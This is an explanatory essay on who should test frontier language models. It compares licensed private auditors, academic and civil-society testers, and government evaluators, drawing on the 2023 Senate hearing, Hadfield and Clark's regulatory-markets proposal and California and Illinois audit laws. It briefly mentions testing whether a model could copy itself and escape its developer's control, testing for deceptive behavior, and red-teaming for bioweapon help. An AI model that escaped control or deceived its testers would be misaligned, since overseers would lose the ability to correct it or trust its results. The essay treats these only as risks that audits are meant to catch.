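# Who should test frontier language models: licensed private auditors, outside researchers or government evaluators

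## What was to be tested, and why was the tester in dispute?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2022 and 2023 most were large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and, by doing so repeatedly, can answer questions, summarize documents and write computer code. Writers at the time often used the broader term "foundation model" for any large model on which other companies could build products, whether or not it was among the most capable.

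A frontier language model gains its abilities through training, and people discover them mostly by trying the model out. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023), who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, admitted that its staff could not anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure before release. Someone therefore has to test the models, and at first the developers did. By the middle of 2023 many critics, and some developers, wanted outsiders to take part, but they disagreed about which ones. Some wanted a market of private auditors licensed by the state, some wanted academics and civil-society groups, and some wanted a testing body staffed by the state.

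### Evaluations, audits and the three steps

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks the model or the developer's practices against a stated standard. For example, measuring how often a chatbot gets drug interactions wrong is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an outsider compares the error rate with a limit set in advance.

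The literature does not consistently distinguish audits from evaluations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory evaluations as audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, lists evaluation as one of five kinds of audit in its statement of purpose, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. The distinction still matters because an audit needs a standard, and in 2023 there were hardly any. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, reports one commenter's view that auditors who can be sued for false assurance should answer something close to a yes-or-no question. The agency added that without agreed standards, an audit may become a weighing of many factors, and its results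 can be compared only if the auditor discloses its scope and method. Much of what people called auditing in 2023 was, strictly speaking, evaluation.

Stein and colleagues divide testing into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. A small case illustrates these steps. In the spring of 2023, Senator Amy Klobuchar's office asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place, a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and to say where voters should go instead. Klobuchar recounted at a hearing that the draft sent them to 1234 Elm Street, an address the model had made up (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

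To turn that anecdote into an audit, someone first has to develop the test by writing, say, a thousand such requests for different counties, getting the correct addresses from election offices, and deciding how many invented ones are too many. Then someone collects the evidence by running every request, probably several times because a model can word its answer differently on each run, and saving the answers. Finally, someone judges the results by comparing the answers with the official lists, deciding whether the errors matter, and saying what the developer must do about them.

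The tester's identity matters partly because every step leaves room for discretion. On development, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, pointed out in the same hearing that if the test material is already in the training data, a good score may reflect memory, and outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not told them what GPT-4 was trained on. Judgment leaves even more room for discretion. Klobuchar and Altman drew different conclusions from the same output, the Elm Street tweet. Klobuchar treated it as a plain failure, while Altman replied that a user can check a draft before posting it, and that OpenAI watches for people who generate such tweets in bulk, "even if generating one tweet is okay". A developer could therefore hire the most scrupulous outsider to collect evidence and still settle the outcome by keeping development and judgment for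 itself.

### How far inside the tester can see

Testers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access they see only the inputs and outputs, as a paying customer does, which is enough to run the polling test and count the mistakes. With gray-box access they also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to alternative next words. From these they might learn whether the false address was a near certainty or one guess among many. With white-box access they see all of the internals, including the weights, the numbers set in training, so they can study how the model arrives at an answer.

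More access generally permits a better test, but it also gives the tester more that a rival company or a hostile state would want. Stein and colleagues judge that black-box tests need comparatively little sensitive information, while adversarial tests (attempts to force a model into dangerous behavior) with deeper access cost more and yield findings that could themselves show someone how to misuse the model.

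### Who selects, who pays, who can act

Three choices separate the proposals of 2022 and 2023 from one another better than the names of the testers do.

One question is who selects the tester. An auditor that relies on the audited company to reappoint it has a reason to be lenient, while one that relies on a public body has, at least in principle, a reason to do good work. Stein and colleagues add that this is an ideal, since many publicly appointed auditors have their own conflicts of interest, for example from consulting on the side. Another question is who pays, which can be separate from who selects, as when a regulator assigns an auditor and requires the developer to pay. The last is who can act on the result. A tester may only be able to publish its findings, or it may report to an agency that can block a release. Apollo Research, which would itself be one of the auditors, holds that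 auditors' recommendations improve safety only if a regulator backs them.

The candidates differ on each count. Academics can appoint themselves, are funded by grants and university salaries, and can publish what they find, but they cannot stop a release. A government evaluator answers to the state and is funded by it, but has no power over releases unless a law grants it. Licensed private auditors would probably be paid by developers, so their independence would depend on how the state grants and withdraws licenses.

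### 2022 and 2023

In early 2022 OpenAI opened a research preview of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and in November it released ChatGPT. OpenAI itself decided whether to release them and how much testing was enough. Companies in the industry normally made these decisions themselves, and the results were sometimes bad. Meta withdrew its model Galactica after problems. In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, known as Sydney, advised a journalist to get a divorce, and Microsoft kept it on the market. Marcus told the Senate that this was when he stopped writing mainly about technical questions and turned to policy.

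GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI did bring in outsiders to test it. Altman says the company spent more than six months testing and improving the model, with help from external experts who worked as a "red team", attacking the system to find its faults. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, made a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. But OpenAI invited these testers and decided for itself what standards the model should meet. Altman wrote in his testimony that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for disallowed content, meaning content that broke OpenAI's usage policies, and was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with such requests. These figures may well be right, but OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the test and graded the results, so a reader in 2023 had no independent way to check them.

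Proposals soon followed. An open letter asked for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 27,000 people had signed it by mid-May, according to Marcus, one of the signatories. That spring, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market of private regulators licensed by government. In early May the chief executives of the leading companies went to the White House, and US agencies promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws (Fortune, 2023). In November the British government founded its AI Safety Institute, with its own staff to test models.

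### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Between those dates a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses under oath: Altman; Marcus, by then an emeritus professor at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Their answers, as Hendrix transcribed them, compare as follows.

| | Altman (OpenAI) | Marcus (NYU) | Montgomery (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
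| A new agency? | Yes | Yes, at cabinet level, and an international one too | "I don't think so"; later a qualified yes |
| Licenses? | Yes, above a threshold of capability, and revocable | Yes, after a safety case like those drug makers submit | "Potentially", for some tools |
| Independent audits? | Yes, by experts outside both company and agency | Yes, by qualified scientists, before and after release | Did not ask for them; companies would assess high-risk uses and attest to it |

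Altman and Marcus proposed quite different triggers for oversight, though they look close in the table and Marcus said more than once that he agreed with Altman. Altman said a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be the easiest rule to write, but he preferred to require a license for models with certain capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He also said models should have to pass tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had future systems in mind and that the models of the day did not call for a licensing agency.

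Marcus based his proposal on the size of a product's audience. If a company is about to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He proposed a process modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which the developer would have to argue that benefits outweigh harms and outside scientists would review the argument. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. A product as popular as ChatGPT would have gone through this review, though in May 2023 it would not have needed a license from the agency Altman proposed.

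Altman's position on how much power the state should have is a little less clear than his oral answers suggest. In his written proposals, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day, he asked for internal and external tests before release and for publication of the results, but he spoke of "licensing or registration". Under registration, an agency would learn about models but, unlike a licensing agency, could not refuse them.

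Montgomery disagreed with both men about what should be regulated. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and thought existing regulators could start enforcing them at once, while a new agency might cause delay. Her position would largely remove the question of who tests a frontier model, since a general model would be scrutinized only as part of a product. This position has two difficulties. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with something close to election fraud, so sorting uses by risk leaves open what to do about the tool itself. Montgomery also agreed with Senator Christopher Coons that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. In a comment that NTIA quotes, IBM did make some room for outside checks, saying that companies should document their assessments of high-risk uses in detail and keep them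 in a form others can audit.

The senators were divided over a new agency. Lindsey Graham wanted one that could issue and revoke licenses, and pressed Montgomery, who doubted the need for it. Peter Welch said the country absolutely had to have one. The subcommittee's two leaders were more wary. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that company scientists would "run circles" around any agency without scientific expertise of its own. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. He had also warned that industry could capture the regulator, leading to rules so burdensome that only the big companies could meet them.

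Nobody at the hearing settled who the independent auditors would be. Altman referred to "independent agencies or companies" without choosing between them, and none of the three witnesses said who would pick the auditors or pay them. The next day Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that Altman's support for licensing and mandatory audits matched other expert assessments, but that the details would be the hard part, starting with the metrics (CNAS 2023).

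### What the experts agreed on

A survey that closed a week before the hearing shows how far that agreement went. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports 51 replies from 92 invited specialists, collected between April 26 and May 8. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Third-party model audits ranked near the top. Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed somewhat or strongly, and the mean rating was 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2.

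There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and acknowledge a likely bias toward people they knew. About half of the respondents (25) worked at the labs in question. The researchers also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement across the whole list. The full item on audits, for example, is "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." It does not specify whether the third party is an accounting firm, a university group or a ministry. The only institutional detail is the verb "commission", since a lab that commissions an audit selects the auditor and presumably pays for the work. A respondent who wanted government inspectors and one who wanted a consultancy could both reasonably tick "strongly agree".

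Support was weaker for statements that did name an outsider. Giving independent researchers access to models already on the market averaged 1.2. Notifying a state actor before deployment averaged 0.9, with lab employees at 0.5 and academics at 1.5. Letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release averaged 0.7. The differences between sectors on these items were not statistically significant and the groups were small, so those differences are weak evidence. The drop from 1.8 is harder to dismiss, although the statements also differ in what they would have the outsider do.

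Twenty-one of the invited experts met online on May 5 to discuss how to make such practices concrete. Some proposed a system of third-party audits to check that labs follow best practice. The group also listed questions for further research, including what a robust auditing ecosystem would consist of.

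## How would licensed private auditors work?

The Senate hearing left open who would pick the outside auditors and who would pay them. A few weeks earlier, Hadfield and Clark (2023) had offered an answer in *Regulatory Markets*, proposing that governments license private regulators and require companies that build or use AI to buy the services of one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed the idea in a preprint in December 2019, and its fullest statement is the paper's final version, published in the law journal *Jurimetrics* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

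In 2023 Clark worked for Anthropic and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two companies that the scheme would oversee. These ties are a reason to look hard at their claim that governments cannot do this work themselves, though the scheme would also make those companies pay for their own supervision.

### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark designed the scheme to cure two failures, which they call a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

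Governments have a technical deficit because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal text into requirements an engineer can test. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to assess systemic risks to public health, safety and security, but it does not specify in technical terms what counts as such a harm, how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody yet has a working standard for what makes an AI system "unbiased" or "robust", although such words now appear in law.

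Governments know this, and most have left the details to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national bodies whose committees are mostly engineers from industry. Hadfield and Clark think it is a mistake to rely on these bodies. The ISO standard for managing AI systems requires a business to adopt a policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess the impacts of its systems and keep records, but the business decides what fairness means and how to measure it.

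Hadfield and Clark argue that better technical standards would not be enough because of the democratic deficit, in which private bodies that answer to no voter make political choices. Most members of ISO's committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public cannot easily read the results. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a license that forbade sharing them. (In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that standards which European law relies on must be free to read.) They think opening the committees to more people would not solve the problem, since some of the questions are not for engineers to settle. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode. But people disagree about what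 counts as discrimination. Courts handle that question with legal concepts and case law, whereas ISO's 2021 report on bias offers statistical measures.

Hadfield and Clark regard two of the developers' own safety methods, red teaming and training a model on human ratings of its answers, as good examples of the technology that regulation needs. But they also object that company managers decide what these methods aim at and when the results are good enough.

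One of Hadfield and Clark's own examples makes government's technical deficit look less inevitable. A 2024 Chinese standard, which implements the government's 2023 rules on generative AI, requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A body working under state authority therefore turned a law into numerical requirements, and did so quickly. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody knows how the rules affect the quality and cost of the systems. A refusal rate on a prepared list is also relatively easy to measure, and regulators can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone plan an attack.

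### How the market would run

In a regulatory market, the government first decides what result it wants. It may express that result as a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's system approves, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. Public officials choose the goal through ordinary public procedures, and Hadfield and Clark rely on this step to repair the democratic deficit.

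Private organizations, for-profit or nonprofit, then apply for a license. An applicant must show that its way of regulating achieves the result. The government licenses several regulators in each field, because the scheme depends on competition among them, and requires every company in the field to contract with one. The contract and the government's authorization together give the private regulator the power to impose requirements and collect fines.

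Companies choose their regulator and may switch. They would compare prices and how much trouble each regulator causes them. They are not supposed to shop for leniency, because a regulator that fails to achieve the result the government requires should lose its license, so the government has to check results. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could audit random samples of transactions from the banks that use a given regulator, to see how much money laundering goes undetected. Officials could also test the systems a regulator has approved by attacking them. If a regulator fails these tests, the government can put conditions on its license, suspend it or revoke it.

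Even with the legal power to close a private regulator, the government would struggle to do so if that regulator served most of an industry. Hadfield and Clark would therefore consider capping each regulator's market share and adopting rules that make it easy for companies to switch. They also concede that where only two or three companies build a kind of AI, competition between regulators may never develop.

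Licensing private auditors would leave the government with fewer organizations to supervise. In Hadfield and Clark's example, officials would supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark put more weight on investment, though. Investors put billions into making AI more capable because they expect a return, and very little into tools for overseeing it. A legal duty to buy oversight would create customers, which would give engineers a reason to leave the developers and start companies that build such tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies can do this, because governments are not set up to take the financial risks of invention. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and a longtime advocate of leaving AI regulation to industry, endorsed a market in AI testing companies in January 2024.

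### Why a private regulator is more than an auditor

An auditor has a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, though people often describe the proposal as a market for audits. In the polling-place example, a public body might rule that a chatbot may send voters to a wrong address in at most one answer out of a hundred, and prescribe the test. An auditor would run the test, compare the result with the limit and sign a report.

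The government would give a private regulator only a goal, such as preventing chatbots from misleading voters about where to vote, and the regulator would decide how to meet it. It might require the developer to connect the chatbot to official election listings, or to have it decline such questions in the last week before an election. It might also run an automated monitor on the live service and fine the developer when errors rise. Testing has three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. An auditor mostly collects evidence and does some judging, while a private regulator does all three within the government's goal and also writes rules.

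The scheme also differs from two familiar ways of regulating without detailed instructions. Under performance-based regulation, the government sets a result and the company decides how to reach it. Under management-based regulation, the company assesses its own risks and writes a plan for handling them, which an official or a certifier may check. Most AI law so far is management-based. Hadfield and Clark would move the choice of method from the company to an outsider that has several clients and can lose its license.

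### Seven regulators and three countries

Hadfield and Clark show how the market would work across borders with an example about facial recognition, where the goal is for a system to work equally well for different demographic groups. The version below adapts their example to language models. It keeps their seven regulators and pattern of licenses, and the rest is invented for illustration.

Three countries want chatbots to give voters correct information about where and how to vote. Regulators 1, 2 and 3 require chatbots to connect to official election listings, and they inspect the connection. Regulators 4, 5 and 6 sample real answers and count the mistakes. Regulator 7 convenes jury-like panels of citizens, who read conversations and decide whether a voter would have been misled.

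Country A licenses all seven regulators. Country B has no confidence in Regulator 7's panels, so it licenses only Regulators 1 to 6. Country C does not believe that good inputs guarantee good answers, so it licenses only Regulators 4 to 7. A developer that hires Regulator 1 can therefore operate in A and B, and one that hires Regulator 4 can operate in all three. A developer that prefers Regulator 7's panels can operate in A and C, and can also hire Regulator 6 if B's market is worth the expense.

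Each country also sets its own limit. If A tolerates one wrong answer in 100, B one in 200 and C one in 500, Regulator 4 can test for all three with the same method, changing only the sample size. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For 95% confidence, A would therefore need an error-free sample of about 300 answers, B about 600 and C about 1,500. A developer that passes the largest test meets all three limits, so the governments don't need to agree on a common one.

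Hadfield and Clark see regulatory markets as a way around international negotiation, which has a poor record. An effort to harmonize rules for medical devices, for example, began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. In a regulatory market, the United States and China could each license only the regulators they trusted, and poorer countries could rely on checks that richer ones had already made. A developer would surely lobby other countries to license the regulator it uses, but a country that gave in could later change its mind without breaking a treaty.

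The example also shows that the scheme's hardest demand on governments is to run full evaluations of their own. Regulator 1 inspects its clients' connections to election listings but doesn't count wrong addresses, so Country B has to draw its own 600 answers and check them to find out whether those clients stay under one error in 200. Hadfield and Clark admit that governments would still have to recruit technical experts, and say only that the scheme may ease the difficulty. It does save governments work in a case like this one, because counting wrong addresses is much easier than building a chatbot that gives none, but only if errors are frequent enough to count.

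### When there is nothing to count

The risks that worried Altman in 2023 are of a different sort, as is Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier models, the danger that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. For this risk, the government would announce a date by which it expects to license independent red-teaming companies and a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with one. It would appoint a group of experts to grant the licenses. At first they would apply a general principle, that a company's testing "warrants high confidence" that outsiders cannot use state-of-the-art attacks to get real help with a bioweapon from the model. They would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, advise likely applicants, judge the first applications and re-examine the licensed companies fairly often. Over time they would replace some of the principle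 with specific requirements or numbers.

Hadfield and Clark name plausible applicants, including Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, tested for Anthropic in 2023 whether the company's systems could speed up work on biological weapons, and Deloitte bought it the following year. Hadfield and Clark expect such nonprofits to either raise much more philanthropic money or become startups.

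Proponents describe this system as regulation by outcome, but the description fits less well than it does for banks and cars. Officials can compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators, but they cannot compare the number of bioweapon attacks, because there will hopefully be none. A careless red-teaming company would have the same perfect record for years as an excellent one. The government's experts would therefore be judging the quality of the testing itself, as any agency that inspects laboratories does. Competition also becomes more dangerous, because the argument that companies cannot shop for leniency assumes the government will notice when a lenient regulator gets bad results.

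The best fix is probably one that Hadfield and Clark propose for drones with facial recognition. They suggest that the government attack the approved systems itself to see whether the private regulator's procedures work. A government that did the same with a sample of approved language models would have a result to measure, but it would need its own red team, about as good as the auditors it licenses.

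### What legislatures have taken from the proposal

No legislature has adopted the whole scheme, but several American bills contain parts of it. The table compares these bills on the features that define a regulatory market.

| | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) | Great American AI Act (federal draft, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
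| Does the state set the outcomes? | Only a general duty of reasonable care | No | No | No, only voluntary standards |
| Does the state license the private body? | No | Compulsory registration, plus an optional higher status | No | Yes |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every year | Yes, twice a year |
| Does the private body write rules for developers? | No | No | No | No |
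| Can the state withdraw its permission? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models hire a third-party auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check whether they complied with the bill. A state agency would have written rules for these audits. Hadfield and Clark also wanted to require developers to buy oversight, but the bill's auditors would have needed no license and had no authority to regulate anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

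California did enact a weaker law on frontier models in 2025, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, which makes it management-based regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, one version of SB 53 would have required an independent auditor to check each year whether developers followed their own protocols and to send the results to the state's attorney general. That clause was dropped, as were the audit clauses in bills on companion chatbots and health care. As of the hearing, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems.

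The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other industry groups wrote a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill on auditors. They argued that auditors should be certified as well as independent, owe enforceable duties of confidentiality and impartiality, and work to clear standards. They also said the existing supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of any framework for deciding who may conduct them. The industry groups had a point about standards, though it also suits companies that would rather not be audited. TechNet later opposed SB 813, a bill meant to supply part of the missing framework, arguing that different states' frameworks would conflict.

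California then worked on the framework for audits first and left the duty to be audited for later. As it stood in July, SB 813 was quite close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. A seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers who wanted to show that they exceeded the minimum. Specialist auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have tested systems against the advanced level. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that supported the bill, said the state would set outcomes such as safety and privacy and accredited experts would verify that AI systems achieve them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field in which companies use AI.

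The bill that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 no longer included the commission or either level of standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. Applicants must show that they have qualified staff and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The law therefore keeps Hadfield and Clark's idea that private bodies should invent the methods, but drops their idea that public officials should first decide what those methods have to achieve.

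An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO also may not depend on the company for its operations or management. In deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency has to consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. These grounds concern the IVO's own behavior. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a regulator with good records could still lose its license because the companies it regulates keep doing harm, and no ground on California's list addresses such harm as directly.

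The law does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the law a voluntary framework.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the agency, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney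 general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the company for twelve months after the audit, but the digest of the final version mentions only the ban during it.

According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous twelve months. To register, an auditor submits its business details, its certifications, a list of the laws under which it audits and a description of its procedures. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's license, registration does not require an auditor to demonstrate that its approach works, so a bad auditor could register easily, although it could later lose its registration.

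### Should an audit protect a developer in court?

If audits are voluntary, developers need a reason to get them. An earlier draft of SB 813 offered a strong incentive. Certifying bodies, which the bill abbreviated as MROs, would have examined AI systems. LegiPlex's summary of that draft, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers when people sued over harm from a certified model.

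There is a reasonable case for such a presumption. It would create demand for audits without a mandate, which legislators had repeatedly failed to pass. It would also help courts, because a jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care before releasing a model will find the evidence hard to follow, and the opinion of a qualified outsider who examined the model beforehand would be of some help.

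One objection to giving certified developers legal protection is that it would make claims harder to win for people who were harmed and had no part in the arrangement between developer and certifier. If a certificate is valuable mainly as a legal shield, developers will also look for the certifier who grants it most easily. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their errors while no government body formally supervised them, an example Hadfield and Clark themselves give as a warning. Shielding the agencies is different from shielding their clients, but both reduce the number of people who can be held liable for a careless judgment. A certificate also describes a model on the day of the test, while developers keep updating their products and users keep finding new things to do with them.

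Defenders can answer that the presumption could be rebuttable, so an injured person could still win by proving negligence, and that the state could revoke the license of any certifier that sold easy certificates. The second answer depends on how well the state supervises certifiers. It would be fairly convincing if officials measured results, but it is much less so under SB 813, where they mostly check the IVO's conduct.

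The legislature settled on something weaker. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The clause entered the bill in July among amendments that responded to comments from interested groups. Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer. Under AB 1405, the report has to list the deficiencies the auditor found and the measures that would fix them, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use any deficiency the developer had ignored. A cautious company might therefore decide it is safer not to be audited. The clause alone will probably do little to create a market for audits.

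### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brings the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 1, 2027. The order also speeds up the register of auditors, though Mondaq's summary gives the register's new deadline as May 1, 2027, in one place and December 1, 2027, in another.

The order also calls on national experts to help the agency draw up recommendations on stronger measures, which it must submit by November 16, 2026. They have to consider whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers' offices as embedded assessors, and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They must also consider a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify, and wider incident reporting that would include cases in which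 people lose control of a system. SB 813 does not require developers to buy verification from an IVO, so a duty to submit to it would fill that gap. Much of this would presumably need new legislation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements, and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

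In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signaled that he would sign it. The bill applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It resembles California's SB 53 but also requires these developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must include any material departures from the law, an assessment of internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. State officials may read the reports, and developers must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

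Unlike California, Illinois has no register or license for auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which makes sense for a company's accounts, but such standards barely exist for frontier models. The more serious limit is that auditors largely compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own document, because the bill's central duty is for developers to write a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but would have no ground for complaint if the company had promised too little, so the democratic deficit would remain despite the outside audit.

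A federal proposal would combine licensing with mandatory audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their audit results, and suspend or revoke licenses. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and, unlike the Illinois auditor, also assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The Center could refer cases to the attorney general.

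This is the closest that any of these bills comes to a regulatory market, and Clark's company, Anthropic, has been moving in the same direction. In 2024 it argued that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement but the details needed years of trial. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party of models above a threshold of computing power, with a power to block or reverse a release. In an accompanying framework, Anthropic suggests that governments explore licensing evaluators, and that they fund evaluators directly or arrange a pool of money so that none depends on a single developer.

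The IVOs in the federal draft would be licensed auditors. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but they could not write rules for the developer or fine it. Because the Center's standards for developers would be voluntary, each IVO would have to decide for itself what "adequate" means. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that decision before any licenses were issued.

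## What is the case for academic and civil-society testers?

Under the American audit laws and bills of 2024 to 2026, the developer usually hires the auditor. But many of the best-known discoveries about harmful algorithms came from people the company had not hired. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analyzed a program that predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Northpointe, which sold the program, had no contract with the journalists and no say in what they published.

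Two papers use this record to argue that outsiders deserve a formal place in the testing of AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares AI audits with audits in other industries, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports a survey of people who audit algorithms. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on both. The papers came out shortly before ChatGPT and deal mostly with hiring tools, facial recognition and online advertising, so applying them to frontier models takes some care.

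### Questions a company would not ask

A company that audits itself, or hires someone to do it, decides what the auditor looks for. Raji and colleagues point out that a firm selling prediction software to police forces will put its customers, the police, first, while the people the police stop may want something different from the product. Company auditors also tend to pick problems that are easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, of focusing on statistical fairness and neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked. Apollo Research adds that in-house auditors may go easy on a system because they don't want to be seen as slowing down their colleagues.

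Outside testers can study questions the company hasn't. In the case of the chatbot that invented a polling place, the developer might count how often it gives wrong addresses in English, while a community group in Minneapolis might want to know how often it gives them to Somali speakers. The developer may have left out that test because it never thought of it, not because it was hiding anything.

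The best example of outsiders speaking for people who are harmed is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, regularly tested facial recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues it did not measure demographic differences until after *Gender Shades*. When it did, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

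Because outside researchers don't work for the company they are testing, they can also publish findings it would rather keep private. When HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products, it made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. Google dismissed members of its AI ethics team who had criticized large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias. Outside researchers can also check whether a company has fixed a problem. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook's system for delivering job and housing ads still discriminated after the company had said it would stop.

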